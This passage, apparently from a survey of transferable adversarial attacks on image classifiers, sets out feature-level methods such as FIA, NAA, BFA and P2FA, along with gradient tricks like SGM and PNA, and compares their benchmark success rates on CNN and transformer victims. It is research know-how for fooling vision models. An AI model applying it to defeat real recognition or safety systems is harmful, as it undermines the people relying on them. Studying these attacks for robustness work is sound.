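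Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP, 2018) keeps the usual loss $J$ and adds two terms to it. The attacker maximises

$$J(x^{adv},y)+\lambda\sum_k\big\|T(a_k(x^{adv}))-T(a_k(x))\big\|_2+\eta\,\big\|K*(x^{adv}-x)\big\|_1$$

The middle term adds up feature distances over many layers. The function $T(a)=\mathrm{sign}(a)\,|a|^{1/2}$ compresses large activations (4 becomes 2), so a few very strong ones can't dominate the sum. The last term blurs the perturbation with a small kernel $K$ and grows with the magnitude of the result. This favours smooth perturbations, because neighbouring changes of opposite sign cancel when blurred. The constants $\lambda$ and $\eta$ balance the three terms.

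### Splitting at the mean: FDA

FDA gives each activation a direction, but doesn't compute a gradient to find it. At each position in a feature map, it takes the mean over all channels of the clean image. It assumes that activations above the mean support the current prediction and that those below it do not. The attack then maximises

$$\sum_k\Big(\log\big\|\{a_{k,j}(x^{adv}): j\ \text{below}\}\big\|_2-\log\big\|\{a_{k,j}(x^{adv}): j\ \text{above}\}\big\|_2\Big)$$

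so it raises the weak activations and lowers the strong ones, at every layer of the network. The logarithm makes proportional changes count, which stops layers with large activations from dominating the sum.

FDA's split around the mean is a rough guide to importance. In the three-feature example used for FIA, the activations of A, B and C were 2, 3 and 1. If these are three channels at one position, their mean is 2, so FDA would lower B, raise C and not target A. FIA's weights for the three were 0.98, 0.07 and −0.20, so FDA would attack B, which is strong but unreliable, and miss A, which contributes most to the decision.

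### Going further in a known direction: ILA

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from an adversarial image $x'$ that another attack has already made. It looks for a new image $x''$ whose features move further the same way, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ILA}}=-\big(a_k(x'')-a_k(x)\big)\cdot\big(a_k(x')-a_k(x)\big)$$

Both $x$ and $x'$ stay fixed, so this is a weighted sum of the new image's activations plus a constant. The weights are the feature changes the earlier attack made, with the sign reversed, so ILA puts the most weight on the features that attack changed most. If it lowered A by 0.5 and B by 2, ILA puts four times as much weight on lowering B.

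A second version separates the size of the change from its direction. With $\delta'$ and $\delta''$ for the two feature changes, it minimises

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\|\delta''\|_2}{\|\delta'\|_2}-\frac{\delta''\cdot\delta'}{\|\delta''\|_2\,\|\delta'\|_2}$$

A larger $\alpha$ lets the features leave the original direction if they move further by doing so.

### Following the score along a path: NAA

Most later attacks keep FIA's idea that a feature's importance depends on its effect on the correct class, but they measure this effect differently. Zhang, Wu and colleagues' Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) adds up each activation's contribution as the image changes gradually from a baseline $x'$, usually plain black, to the photograph $x$.

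Let $F$ be the surrogate's output for the correct class and $x_\alpha=x'+\alpha(x-x')$ a point on the straight line between the two images. The total rise in $F$ is an integral along the line:

$$F(x)-F(x')=\int_0^1 (x-x')\cdot\nabla_x F(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

All of this rise passes through layer $k$, so the chain rule divides it among the activations there. The share of activation $j$ is

$$A_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}(x_\alpha)\;\Big[\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\Big]\,d\alpha$$

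The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to the activation, and the bracket measures how fast the activation changes along the path. Over a whole layer, the shares add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.

Computing the bracket with a separate backward pass for each activation would be far too slow, since VGG-16's conv3_3 has about 800,000 of them. NAA assumes instead that the two factors vary independently along the path, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The average of the bracket is simply the activation's total change, which leaves

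$$A_j\approx\big(a_j(x)-a_j(x')\big)\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}(x_m)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are evenly spaced images on the line. Only $n$ backward passes remain.

The path matters when an output has levelled off. Suppose $F=\min(a,1)$ and the activation $a$ rises steadily from 0 in the black image to 2 in the photograph. The gradient at the photograph is zero, so using that gradient alone gives this activation no importance. Along the path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in $a$ gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in $F$.

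To attack, NAA puts the altered image's activations into the attribution formula, keeps $w_j$ fixed, and minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NAA}}=\sum_{A_j\ge0}f_p(A_j)-\lambda\sum_{A_j<0}f_n(-A_j)$$

The functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ can stress large or small attributions, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the negative ones. If both functions leave their input unchanged and $\lambda=1$, the two sums combine into

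$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NAA}}=\sum_j w_j\,a_j(x^{adv})-\text{constant}$$

This is FIA's loss, so in that setting NAA differs from FIA only in averaging gradients over darkened copies of the image instead of randomly masked ones. The darkened copies all contain the same fine detail, only fainter, so gradients that depend on this detail may not cancel out as they do with random masks.

*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight-line path with a non-linear, adversarial one to estimate more accurately which activations matter for transfer. The images along this path are altered photographs instead of dimmed ones.

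### Better masks: RPA, SAFER and SMP-Attack

The Random Patch Attack (RPA, 2022) keeps FIA's loss but masks square patches as well as single pixels. Later tests alternated among patches 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. Masking a single pixel removes little information, because its neighbours usually have nearly the same colour. A 7×7 patch can remove a whole eye or a piece of texture, so a feature that depends on that detail should show up more clearly in the gradients.

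SAFER also changes only the copies. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that masking and scaling mostly disturb coarse content, while convolutional networks rely heavily on textures and edges. They therefore disturb both. BlockMix divides the photograph into a 5×5 grid and replaces each block, with probability 0.1, by one from an image of another class. Self-Mix then works on the discrete cosine transform $\mathcal D$, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It adds a rotated copy of the spectrum to the original:

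$$\mathcal D^{-1}\big[\mathcal D(x)+0.4\,\mathcal R(\mathcal D(x),\beta)\big]$$

The rotation angle $\beta$ is random, up to 45 degrees in either direction. SAFER adds up the gradients from thirty such copies and uses the result as FIA uses $\Delta$. The printed algorithm computes these gradients from $J$, which the paper elsewhere describes as a loss such as cross-entropy. Because the update has a minus sign, using such a loss would make the image easier to classify, so $J$ must mean the correct class's logit here, as in FIA.

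*SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into irregular patches, so the borders tend to follow the edges of objects. It varies both the size of the patches and how closely they follow the colours. Ignoring colour makes the patches regular and gives RPA's masks, and also shrinking each patch to a single pixel gives FIA's.

SMP-Attack changes the optimisation too. It attacks a shallow layer in the first of its ten steps and a middle layer in the other nine. In VGG-16, the shallow layer is conv1_1, the first convolution, and the middle layer is conv3_3, which FIA usually uses. Taking two steps on the shallow layer worked less well, as did ending with steps on a deep layer.

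### Updating the frozen layers: FMAA and ILPD

FIA computes its weights once, from the clean image, although the features keep changing during the attack. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) introduced FMAA, which recomputes them at each step and adds them to a running total. In outline,

$$\Delta_t=\beta\,\Delta_{t-1}+\bar\Delta(x^{adv}_t)$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the aggregate gradient at the current image and $\beta$ sets how fast old weights fade. The momentum in MI-FGSM steadies the gradient at the pixels, and this does the same for the feature weights. It is expensive. With thirty copies at every step, ten steps need 300 backward passes for the weights, against FIA's 30.

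Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD, 2023) has no explicit weights. It mixes the clean and altered features,

$$\hat a=(1-\beta)\,a_k(x)+\beta\,a_k(x^{adv}),$$

passes the mixture through the upper layers, and raises the ordinary classification loss. If $h$ stands for the layers above $k$, the gradient at the pixels is

$$\beta\,\Big(\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x^{adv}}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_a J\big(h(\hat a),y\big)$$

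The factor $\beta$ in front doesn't affect the direction of the steps, so mixing changes only the point at which the upper layers compute their gradient. With $\beta=1$, ILPD is an ordinary attack. As $\beta$ approaches 0, that point approaches the clean features, where FIA without masks computes its gradient, though ILPD uses cross-entropy instead of the logit.

### Separating shared from specific features: BFA

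Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks*, introduced BFA, which divides features into "white-box" ones, specific to the surrogate, and "black-box" ones, which other networks share. The attacker has only the surrogate, so they have to use it alone to separate the two.

According to the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA takes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative gradient attack. Such an attack, without the sign function, moves the image along the normalised gradient of the loss:

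$$\tilde x_{n+1}=\tilde x_n+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_xJ(\tilde x_n,y)}{\|\nabla_xJ(\tilde x_n,y)\|_2}$$

In FIA's notation, the weights are then the gradients at these images, added up and normalised:

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{BFA}}=\frac1C\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\,\ell_y(\tilde x_n)}{\partial\,a_k(\tilde x_n)}$$

BFA is meant to suppress the white-box features and strengthen the black-box ones. It may work because an attack on the surrogate first breaks the features that only the surrogate relies on. The gradients at the damaged images then show which features still support the correct class, and these are more likely to be shared with other models. BFA damages its copies of the image where the surrogate is weakest, rather than at random as FIA does.

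BFA also changes FIA's loss so that it treats positive and negative factors differently. The review describes this only in words. One simple loss of the kind is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\Delta_j>0}\Delta_j\,a_j(x^{adv})+\lambda\sum_{\Delta_j<0}\Delta_j\,a_j(x^{adv})$$

which equals FIA's when $\lambda=1$. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the budget on removing evidence for the correct class, and a larger one on adding evidence against it. After a ReLU, activations have more room to rise than to fall, so there is a reason to balance the two sides explicitly.

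### Moving the features first: P2FA

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, argue that existing feature-level attacks take only one effective step in feature space, however many they take in pixel space. In FIA, for example, the weights are fixed, so every pixel step is meant to push the features in the same direction. The pixel steps still differ from one another because the lower layers respond differently as the image changes.

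P2FA moves the features themselves several times, guided by their importance, and only then looks for pixels that produce them. In outline, with $\Delta(a)$ for the importance at features $a$,

$$a^{(m+1)}=a^{(m)}-\eta\,\Delta\big(a^{(m)}\big),\qquad x^{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|a_k(x')-a^{(M)}\big\|$$

This helps only if the attacker updates the importance between steps, because several steps in a fixed direction add up to one longer step. Many arrays of activations don't correspond to any image within the budget, so in the second stage the attacker settles for the image whose activations come closest.

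### Results on VGG-16

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues ran most of these attacks from the same ResNet-50. The table gives success rates on VGG-16.

| Attack | What sets the direction | VGG-16 (%) | Difference from FIA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | classification loss only | 57.9 | −13.3 |
| NAA | gradients of darkened copies | 61.6 | −9.6 |
| ILA | feature change of an earlier attack | 68.7 | −2.5 |
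| FIA | gradients of pixel-masked copies | 71.2 | – |
| FMAA | FIA's weights, updated with momentum | 80.1 | +8.9 |
| RPA | gradients of patch-masked copies | 85.8 | +14.6 |
| DANAA | gradients along an adversarial path | 86.3 | +15.1 |
| ILPD | upper layers near the clean features | 87.4 | +16.2 |
| TAP | feature distance at many layers, plus classification loss | over 93 | about +22 |
| BFA | gradients of attacked copies, new loss | 94.1 | +22.9 |
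| P2FA | repeated steps in feature space | 97.9 | +26.7 |

NRDM and FDA are not in the benchmark, and neither are the two 2025 methods SAFER and SMP-Attack.

TAP's result counts against the argument behind FIA. Wang, Guo and colleagues held that distorting features indiscriminately makes an attack overfit to patterns specific to the surrogate. TAP, published three years before FIA, distorts features indiscriminately and still does about 22 points better here. However, it also attacks many layers at once, keeps the classification loss and smooths the perturbation, and the benchmark doesn't test these parts separately. Importance weights may still be useful, but they evidently aren't necessary for a success rate above 90%.

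FMAA and ILPD both beat FIA, and both let the upper layers influence the attack after the first step. Freezing those layers completely, as FIA does, may therefore make the attack less effective. FMAA is weaker evidence for this than ILPD because it also averages over many more copies than FIA.

NAA does worst of the feature-level attacks in the table. This is partly because it is weaker even on the surrogate, which it fooled 84.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for FIA. DANAA, which differs from NAA mainly in the attribution path, scored almost 25 points higher than NAA on VGG-16.

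### What the 2025 papers found

Luo and colleagues tested SAFER on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images at 299×299 pixels, with a budget of 16, ten steps, and thirty copies for every feature-level attack. They attacked the same layers as the FIA and NAA papers. Yang and colleagues also attacked the middle layers used in earlier work, and compared SMP-Attack with more methods, including MFAA, which combines gradients from deeper to shallower layers. The success rates below are again percentages with VGG-16 as the victim. Each column heading names the surrogate and the team that ran the test.

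| Attack | Inception-v3 (Luo) | Inception-v4 (Luo) | ResNet-152 (Luo) | Inception-v3 (Yang) | ResNet-50 (Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 39.6 | 47.7 | 50.3 | – | – |
| FIA | 71.4 | 65.5 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 90.4 |
| RPA | 75.7 | 70.2 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 94.1 |
| NAA | 70.1 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| DANAA | – | – | – | 75.4 | 69.1 |
| BFA | – | – | – | 79.2 | 81.7 |
| MFAA | – | – | – | 81.9 | 94.2 |
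| SAFER | 78.2 | 76.8 | 83.3 | – | – |
| SMP-Attack | – | – | – | 82.3 | 95.6 |

The two teams' results for FIA and RPA agree closely with Inception-v3, the surrogate they share. With ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues obtained a very different ranking from the benchmark's. In their tests, FIA succeeded 90.4% of the time and BFA 81.7%, while the benchmark's success rates were 71.2% for FIA and 94.1% for BFA.

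In Yang and colleagues' tests, computing weights on images that an attack has already damaged helped with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where BFA beat FIA and DANAA beat NAA. With ResNet-50, both results were reversed. In the benchmark, however, BFA and DANAA came out ahead with ResNet-50 too, so the choice of surrogate alone can't explain the reversal.

SMP-Attack has the highest score in both of its columns, but its lead on other victims depends on the surrogate. The supplement to *SMP-Attack* (2025) also gives results for four more undefended networks and five adversarially trained ones. Over all ten victims of the ResNet-50 attacks, SMP-Attack averages 86.8%, RPA 83.9%, FIA 78.1% and BFA 66.3%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SMP-Attack and BFA are practically level at 68.2% and 68.1%. (These averages leave out the surrogate, which most of the printed ones include.)

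The extra stage also more than doubled SMP-Attack's running time, from 5.15 to 11.25 seconds per image. Ordinary RPA took 6.11 seconds and ordinary FIA took 2.74.

SAFER outperforms its rivals on VGG-16 by 2.5 to 6.6 points with all three surrogates. In an ablation with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, BlockMix alone reached 61.6% on VGG-16, Self-Mix alone 70.9%, and the two together 77.5%. FIA's plain random masks had reached 71.4%, more than either transformation alone, so SAFER's advantage comes from combining the two.

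Some direct evidence also supports disturbing fine detail. When Luo and colleagues added noise only to the high frequencies of the copies, attacks using the resulting weights transferred better than the baseline attack, and transfer improved further as the noisy region grew. But the largest region covered most of the spectrum's width and height, so it included more than fine detail.

An attacker can also combine feature-level attacks with changes to the backward pass. Luo and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50 with SGM, LinBP and BPA. SAFER beat the best other feature-level attack by an average of 2.1 points with SGM, 0.7 with LinBP and 2.4 with BPA. NAA, the strongest of the older attacks in their main tests, did worse than the other feature-level attacks in these combinations.

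Neither team tested TAP or P2FA, so it remains open whether the 2025 masking methods improve on the benchmark's best results.

### Weights, loss or optimisation

RPA is the cleanest test of the weights because it shares FIA's loss and update rule and differs only in its masks. It beat FIA on VGG-16 in every comparison above, though the margin varied from 0.5 to 14.6 points. NAA, which in its simplest form also differs only in the copies, ranged from 14.2 points worse than FIA to 4.7 points better. Wang, Ge and colleagues call FIA's weight matrix crucial for transferability. The choice of copies clearly matters, but a more elaborate measure of importance does not necessarily produce a better attack.

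In tests by Luo and colleagues, switching from MI-FGSM to FIA added 18 to 32 points on VGG-16, and SAFER's better weights added another 7 to 11. Most of the progress there came from the initial switch to attacking weighted features, which changed the loss and the weights together and also froze the upper layers.

The benchmark gains are larger for the later changes. Attacks that only refine the weights reach at most about 86%, and every attack above that level also changes the loss or the optimisation. BFA changes the weights and the loss together, so its 23-point gain over FIA can't be divided between them. P2FA's gain may come from its repeated steps in feature space, from updating the importance between them, or from the inversion to pixels. Running P2FA with RPA's masks, or BFA's weights with FIA's loss, would help separate these effects.

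In one experiment, Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the optimisation by adding their shallow first step to FIA, RPA, NAA and a further attribution attack without changing how each method computes its weights. All four attacks improved against convolutional victims, with and without defences. Changing the order in which an attack targets the layers can therefore improve it without a better theory of which features matter.

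## What the surrogate model must look like

SGM needs a surrogate in which the gradient can reach the pixels by routes of different lengths. FIA needs a middle layer whose activations respond to much the same things in a picture as the features of other networks do, whatever routes the gradient takes. VGG-16 meets only the second requirement. It was FIA's best surrogate in the 2021 tests, but SGM has no effect on it.

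### Why SGM does nothing to a plain chain

In a plain chain every layer $H_\ell$ takes its input only from the layer before it. If SGM multiplies the gradient by $\gamma$ at each of $L$ layers, the result is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_L}\,(\gamma H_L')(\gamma H_{L-1}')\cdots(\gamma H_1')=\gamma^L\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}$$

The factor $\gamma^L$ is the same positive number at every pixel. VGG-16 has sixteen layers with trained weights, so $\gamma=0.6$ would shrink the whole gradient to about 0.03% of its size. The sign step then discards the size, so the attack makes the same image as it would without $\gamma$. Momentum doesn't change this, because MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the running sum. An attack that used raw gradients would only take shorter steps.

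For example, if three layers have derivatives 2, −0.5 and 3, their product is −3. Scaling each derivative by $\gamma=0.5$ gives −0.375, and any positive $\gamma$ preserves the sign. In a residual network the sign can flip, because the decay changes how much each path contributes to the gradient.

SGM needs a surrogate with gradient routes of unequal length, not just several routes. VGG's gradient is a sum over many routes, since each convolution mixes many channels, but they all pass through the same sixteen layers and get the same weight. A network built from pairs of parallel branches, with two convolutions in each branch, would be as useless for SGM as VGG.

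### Inception branches

An Inception module has no skip connection, but its branches differ in length. Wang, Mo and colleagues measure a branch by its number of layers with trained weights, so pooling doesn't count. The module they use as an example has four branches: one convolution, pooling followed by one convolution, two convolutions, and three convolutions. Let $P_b'$ be the derivative of branch $b$ and $g_b$ the gradient that arrives at its output. The ordinary gradient at the module's input is

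$$g_1P_1'+g_2P_2'+g_3P_3'+g_4P_4'$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$ at every convolution turns this into

$$\gamma\,g_1P_1'+\gamma\,g_2P_2'+\gamma^2g_3P_3'+\gamma^3g_4P_4'$$

Every term contains at least one $\gamma$, and taking the sign cancels that common factor, as in VGG. The remaining relative weights of 1, 1, $\gamma$ and $\gamma^2$ favor the short branches. The same calculation shows what SGM can use in each of the other designs. The last column uses $\gamma=0.6$, the value in the team's main experiments.

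| Part of the surrogate | Modules or convolutions on each route | Weights | Relative weights at γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG layer | 1 | γ | 1 |
| ResNet block | 0, 1 | 1, γ | 1, 0.6 |
| Inception module | 1, 1, 2, 3 | γ, γ, γ², γ³ | 1, 1, 0.6, 0.36 |
| Transformer layer | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1, γ, γ, γ² | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.36 |

By this measure an Inception module looks much like a transformer layer, even though only the transformer has skip connections.

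With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SGM improved both PGD and SIA, an attack that applies a different random transformation to each block of the image before computing the gradient. Adding SGM raised SIA's success rate against VGG-16 from 44.9% to 80.6%.

Wang, Mo and colleagues also tested how much grading the decay by branch length matters. Applying the decay only once, on the longest branch of each module, gave a success rate of 28.9% on VGG-16, slightly lower than with no decay. The rate fell a little on eight of the ten victims. In a separate test on VGG19, they removed one branch at a time from the backward pass. Removing the branch with three convolutions worked best, with a success rate of 35.3%. A single mild reduction of the longest branch is evidently too weak, but removing it or grading the decay across all branches helps.

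The best $\gamma$ for Inception-v3 was about 0.6, a much milder decay than the 0.2 that suits ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that stronger decay makes the gradient vanish along Inception's branches. More likely, the longer branches lose so much weight relative to the shortest ones that the gradient no longer contains enough information about the image. Uniform shrinkage can't be the problem, because the sign step removes it.

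### Searched architectures and MLP-Mixer

Neural architecture search uses a program to choose how a network's layers connect. The networks it finds tend to have many parallel routes of uneven length, so they meet SGM's requirement. Wang, Mo and colleagues used one called P-DARTS as the surrogate and applied the decay at every ReLU. SGM then raised the success rate of MaskBlock on VGG19 from 22.6% to 31.9%.

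SGM does not require attention in the surrogate either. MLP-Mixer is similar to a vision transformer but uses MLPs in place of self-attention. It keeps the skip connections, so SGM needs no adaptation. With MLP-Mixer as the surrogate, adding SGM to diverse input gained 7.3 points against VGG-16 and 10.4 against ConViT-B, a transformer whose attention layers start with a mild bias toward nearby patches.

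### Transformer blocks

A transformer layer contains two residual modules in a row, attention and an MLP. With $A'$ and $M'$ for their derivatives, SGM changes the gradient through one layer to

$$(1+\gamma M')(1+\gamma A')=1+\gamma M'+\gamma A'+\gamma^2M'A'$$

This is the ResNet formula with two modules per layer. ViT-B, the surrogate in most of these tests, has 24 modules and therefore about 17 million paths. Setting $\gamma=0.6$ lowers the weighted average path length from 12 modules to 9. The same derivation applies to language models, which also consist of transformer blocks.

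The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of PGD with and without SGM for ViT-B and Inception-v3, with $\gamma=0.6$ and a perturbation budget of 16. TNT-S is a transformer that also applies attention within each patch.

| Victim | Inception-v3: PGD | Inception-v3: with SGM | ViT-B: PGD | ViT-B: with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 29.7 | 45.4 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 13.8 | 20.8 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
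| Inception-v4 | 29.6 | 44.9 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Visformer-S | 5.8 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| TNT-S | 10.0 | 17.2 | 26.0 | 32.6 |
| ConViT-B | 2.1 | 3.6 | 17.1 | 22.7 |

SGM helps with both surrogates on every victim, but it helps more with Inception-v3, which has no skip connections, than with ViT-B, which has 24. When the victim is VGG-16, the gain is 15.7 points with Inception-v3 and 4.7 with ViT-B. Part of the gap may come from the choice of $\gamma$, since 0.6 is close to the best value for Inception-v3 but milder than the best value for ViT-B. Even so, the number of skip connections in a surrogate is a poor predictor of how much SGM will help.

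The two modules in a transformer layer also respond differently to decay. Wang, Mo and colleagues gave each its own factor:

$$(1+\gamma_{mlp}M')(1+\gamma_{attn}A')$$

The decay factors for the attention and MLP gradients, $\gamma_{attn}$ and $\gamma_{mlp}$, were each tested at values from 0.1 to 1.0. Decaying only the MLP gradients brought no improvement, so most of SGM's effect on ViT-B depends on the attention gradients. However, when the attention gradients were almost entirely discarded, the attack transferred worse than plain PGD. Decaying both worked best, and the best $\gamma_{mlp}$ hardly depended on $\gamma_{attn}$, so an attacker can tune the two separately.

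Their explanation is that attention picks up many model-specific features, but that a transformer also needs it to find meaningful features at different scales. A moderate decay would then remove more of the model-specific features than of the useful ones. This is a plausible explanation of the success rates, but the researchers didn't measure which features the gradients carried. When they removed modules from only the last layer's backward pass, removing attention helped more than removing the MLP, and removing both helped most. The improvement on VGG19 was only 2.3 points, compared with almost 10 in the original ResNet-18 experiment.

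### What a feature attack needs

FIA can run on any network with a layer whose activations it can weight. The attack transfers only if damaging the features that layer detects also damages features the victim model relies on, which has to be tested empirically.

The surrogate and the victim can store the same feature in different places, because FIA never compares their individual activations. If the surrogate detects fur in one channel and the victim detects it across twenty, an image change that hides the fur will disturb both. Wang, Mo and colleagues trace the case for feature attacks to earlier findings that middle-layer features are very similar across models. Most of the evidence for FIA comes from convolutional surrogates, where the chosen layer usually holds feature maps that have passed through a ReLU.

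A transformer's middle layers hold tokens instead of a CNN's feature maps. Tokens are vectors that represent the image patches and the classification. In ViT-B, each token has 768 values, which can be positive or negative. These differences affect FIA in several ways.

FIA can lower a ReLU activation only to zero, but a token's entries have no lower bound. Suppose an activation is 0.5 and its weight is 1. In a ReLU map, lowering it can reduce the loss by at most 0.5. In a token, the attack can push the same entry to −3 and reduce the loss by 3.5, even if the evidence for the class was gone long before the entry got that low. The direction of a small first step is still right, because a gradient is meaningful for entries of either sign. But the loss keeps falling as the entry falls, so there is no point at which the attack would stop and use its perturbation budget on other entries.

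Layer normalisation makes this worse. Each module rescales a token before using it, so doubling every entry in a token leaves that module's input practically unchanged. It does double the token's share of FIA's loss. If that share is already negative, the attack earns a reward for making the token longer, although the next module won't notice. (The skip connection carries the longer token onward, so later modules do feel some effect.)

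Signed entries also mean that inactive ReLUs no longer block the gradient at the chosen layer, so the attack has more ways to reduce its loss, including some that affect only the surrogate.

FIA's random masks also fit transformers less well. They drop 30% of the pixels, or about 77 of the 256 in a 16×16 patch, so every token changes somewhat but no patch disappears. Hiding whole patches would test more directly which tokens the decision depends on. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but only experiments can show how much each one matters.

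### Feature attacks on transformer surrogates

The most direct test comes from MFAA, one of FIA's successors, which Wang, Mo and colleagues ran on ViT-B. Success rates are in per cent.

| Victim | PGD | MFAA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16.3 | 27.3 | +10.9 |
| VGG19 | 14.7 | 25.1 | +10.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.0 | 10.9 | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 10.0 | 12.9 | +2.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 7.6 | 9.5 | +1.9 |
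| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 5.8 | 7.6 | +1.7 |
| SENet-154 | 7.6 | 9.1 | +1.5 |
| Visformer-S | 7.3 | 4.6 | −2.7 |
| TNT-S | 26.0 | 22.4 | −3.6 |
| ConViT-B | 17.1 | 9.0 | −8.1 |

MFAA outperforms PGD on all seven convolutional victims but does worse on all three that use attention. One would expect the reverse, since a transformer's features should be most similar to those of other transformers. If MFAA ran with momentum, as feature attacks usually do, that could explain some of the gains but not easily the losses, because momentum normally helps against transformers too.

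With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MFAA raised the success rate on Visformer-S from 5.8% to 24.8% and on TNT-S from 10.0% to 34.0%. Inception-v3 is a better surrogate than ViT-B for attacking either of these transformers with MFAA. On ConViT-B the two surrogates are about equal, at 8.0% and 9.0%. Something about ViT-B's features or the way MFAA weights them, rather than the victim models, makes the attack less effective.

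A comparison of two attacks, CDA and BIA, points to the same conclusion. Both train a generator, a network that learns to produce perturbations and can then alter a new image in one pass. CDA trains it on the surrogate's output, while BIA trains it to disrupt the surrogate's features. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, tested both with a budget of 10. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, CDA fooled VGG-16 99.3% of the time and BIA 97.6%. With ViT-B/16 (ViT-B with 16×16 patches) as the surrogate, CDA still fooled VGG-16 92.8% of the time, but BIA fell to 52.9%. BIA also did worse from ViT-B/16 than from VGG-19 on all five transformer victims. ViT-B/16 was thus a poor surrogate for this attack on its features, even though it worked well for the attack on its output.

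Wu, Tan and colleagues then designed dSVA, a feature attack for transformers. An attention layer turns each token into a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to set how much each token draws on every other token, then mixes the values in those proportions. dSVA uses the keys of one transformer and the queries of another, both from the second-to-last layer, rather than the output tokens that earlier attacks would have used. It trains the generator to make the altered image's features point in a different direction from the clean image's. This measure ignores length, so merely making the features larger doesn't help.

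The two surrogates, DINO and MAE, were trained without labels. DINO was trained to produce similar representations for different views of an image, and MAE to fill in missing patches. Attacks on VGG-16 succeeded 86.5% of the time with DINO as the surrogate, 94.4% with MAE, and 96.8% with both.

Transformer features can therefore support a strong attack. But dSVA changes the surrogates' training, the choice of features and the loss, and also weights patches by how much attention they receive, so the comparison with BIA doesn't show which change solved the problem. dSVA also doesn't clearly beat CDA, which attacks the output. With the ordinary ViT-B/16 as surrogate, CDA did better on Swin (62.1% against 59.8%) and PiT (59.7% against 50.5%), though worse on most other victims.

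### Changing the attention gradient: PNA

Attacks designed for transformer surrogates mostly change the backward pass, as SGM does. *Pay No Attention* (PNA), from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), bypasses the attention gradient. The output of an attention layer is the product of the attention weights $W$ and the values $V$, and a small change in the image affects both:

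$$d(WV)=W\,dV+dW\,V$$

PNA treats the attention weights as constants, so it keeps the first term and drops the second. The gradient can still reach other patches through the values. SGM's $\gamma_{attn}$ shrinks both terms together. This difference may explain why PNA can work even though Wang, Mo and colleagues found that nearly discarding the attention module's gradient does harm.

The same paper pairs PNA with PatchOut, which works on the image instead of the gradient. At every step it draws a random set of patches and applies the perturbation $\delta$ only there, using a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The attack maximises

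$$J\big(f(x+M\odot\delta),y\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

The second term rewards a larger perturbation within the budget. The motivation, as with diverse input, is that an attack should overfit less when it uses a different version of the image at each step.

### Trimming token gradients and adding connections: TGR and VDC

Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) removes extreme values from the gradients without changing the paths they take through the network. At the attention and MLP modules, it scales the gradient and sets the most extreme token gradients to zero. If the gradients at four tokens are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 4.0, the last one dominates the gradient that reaches the layers below. Setting it to zero lets the other three determine the direction. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), TGR is based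 on the hypothesis that such outliers cause the attack to overfit.

Virtual Dense Connection (VDC) adds connections that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLP blocks straight back to earlier ones. A virtual connection can be thought of as an added term $u-\mathrm{stop}[u]$, where $\mathrm{stop}$ again blocks the gradient. The term is always zero, so the forward pass doesn't change, but its derivative with respect to $u$ is 1. Like SGM, which weakens the long routes, VDC gives short routes a larger role, in its case by adding new ones.

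Wang, Ge and colleagues measured the success rates (in per cent) of all three methods from a ViT surrogate in their 2026 benchmark. They tested PNA together with PatchOut.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 47.3 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 |
| VDC | 51.6 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 73.8 |
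| TGR | 57.9 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 75.1 |

Of the three, TGR does best on every convolutional victim and about as well as VDC on the transformers. LL2S, which combines sparser attention, shuffled attention heads and several other changes, beats all three on every victim here and reaches 90.1% on VGG-16.

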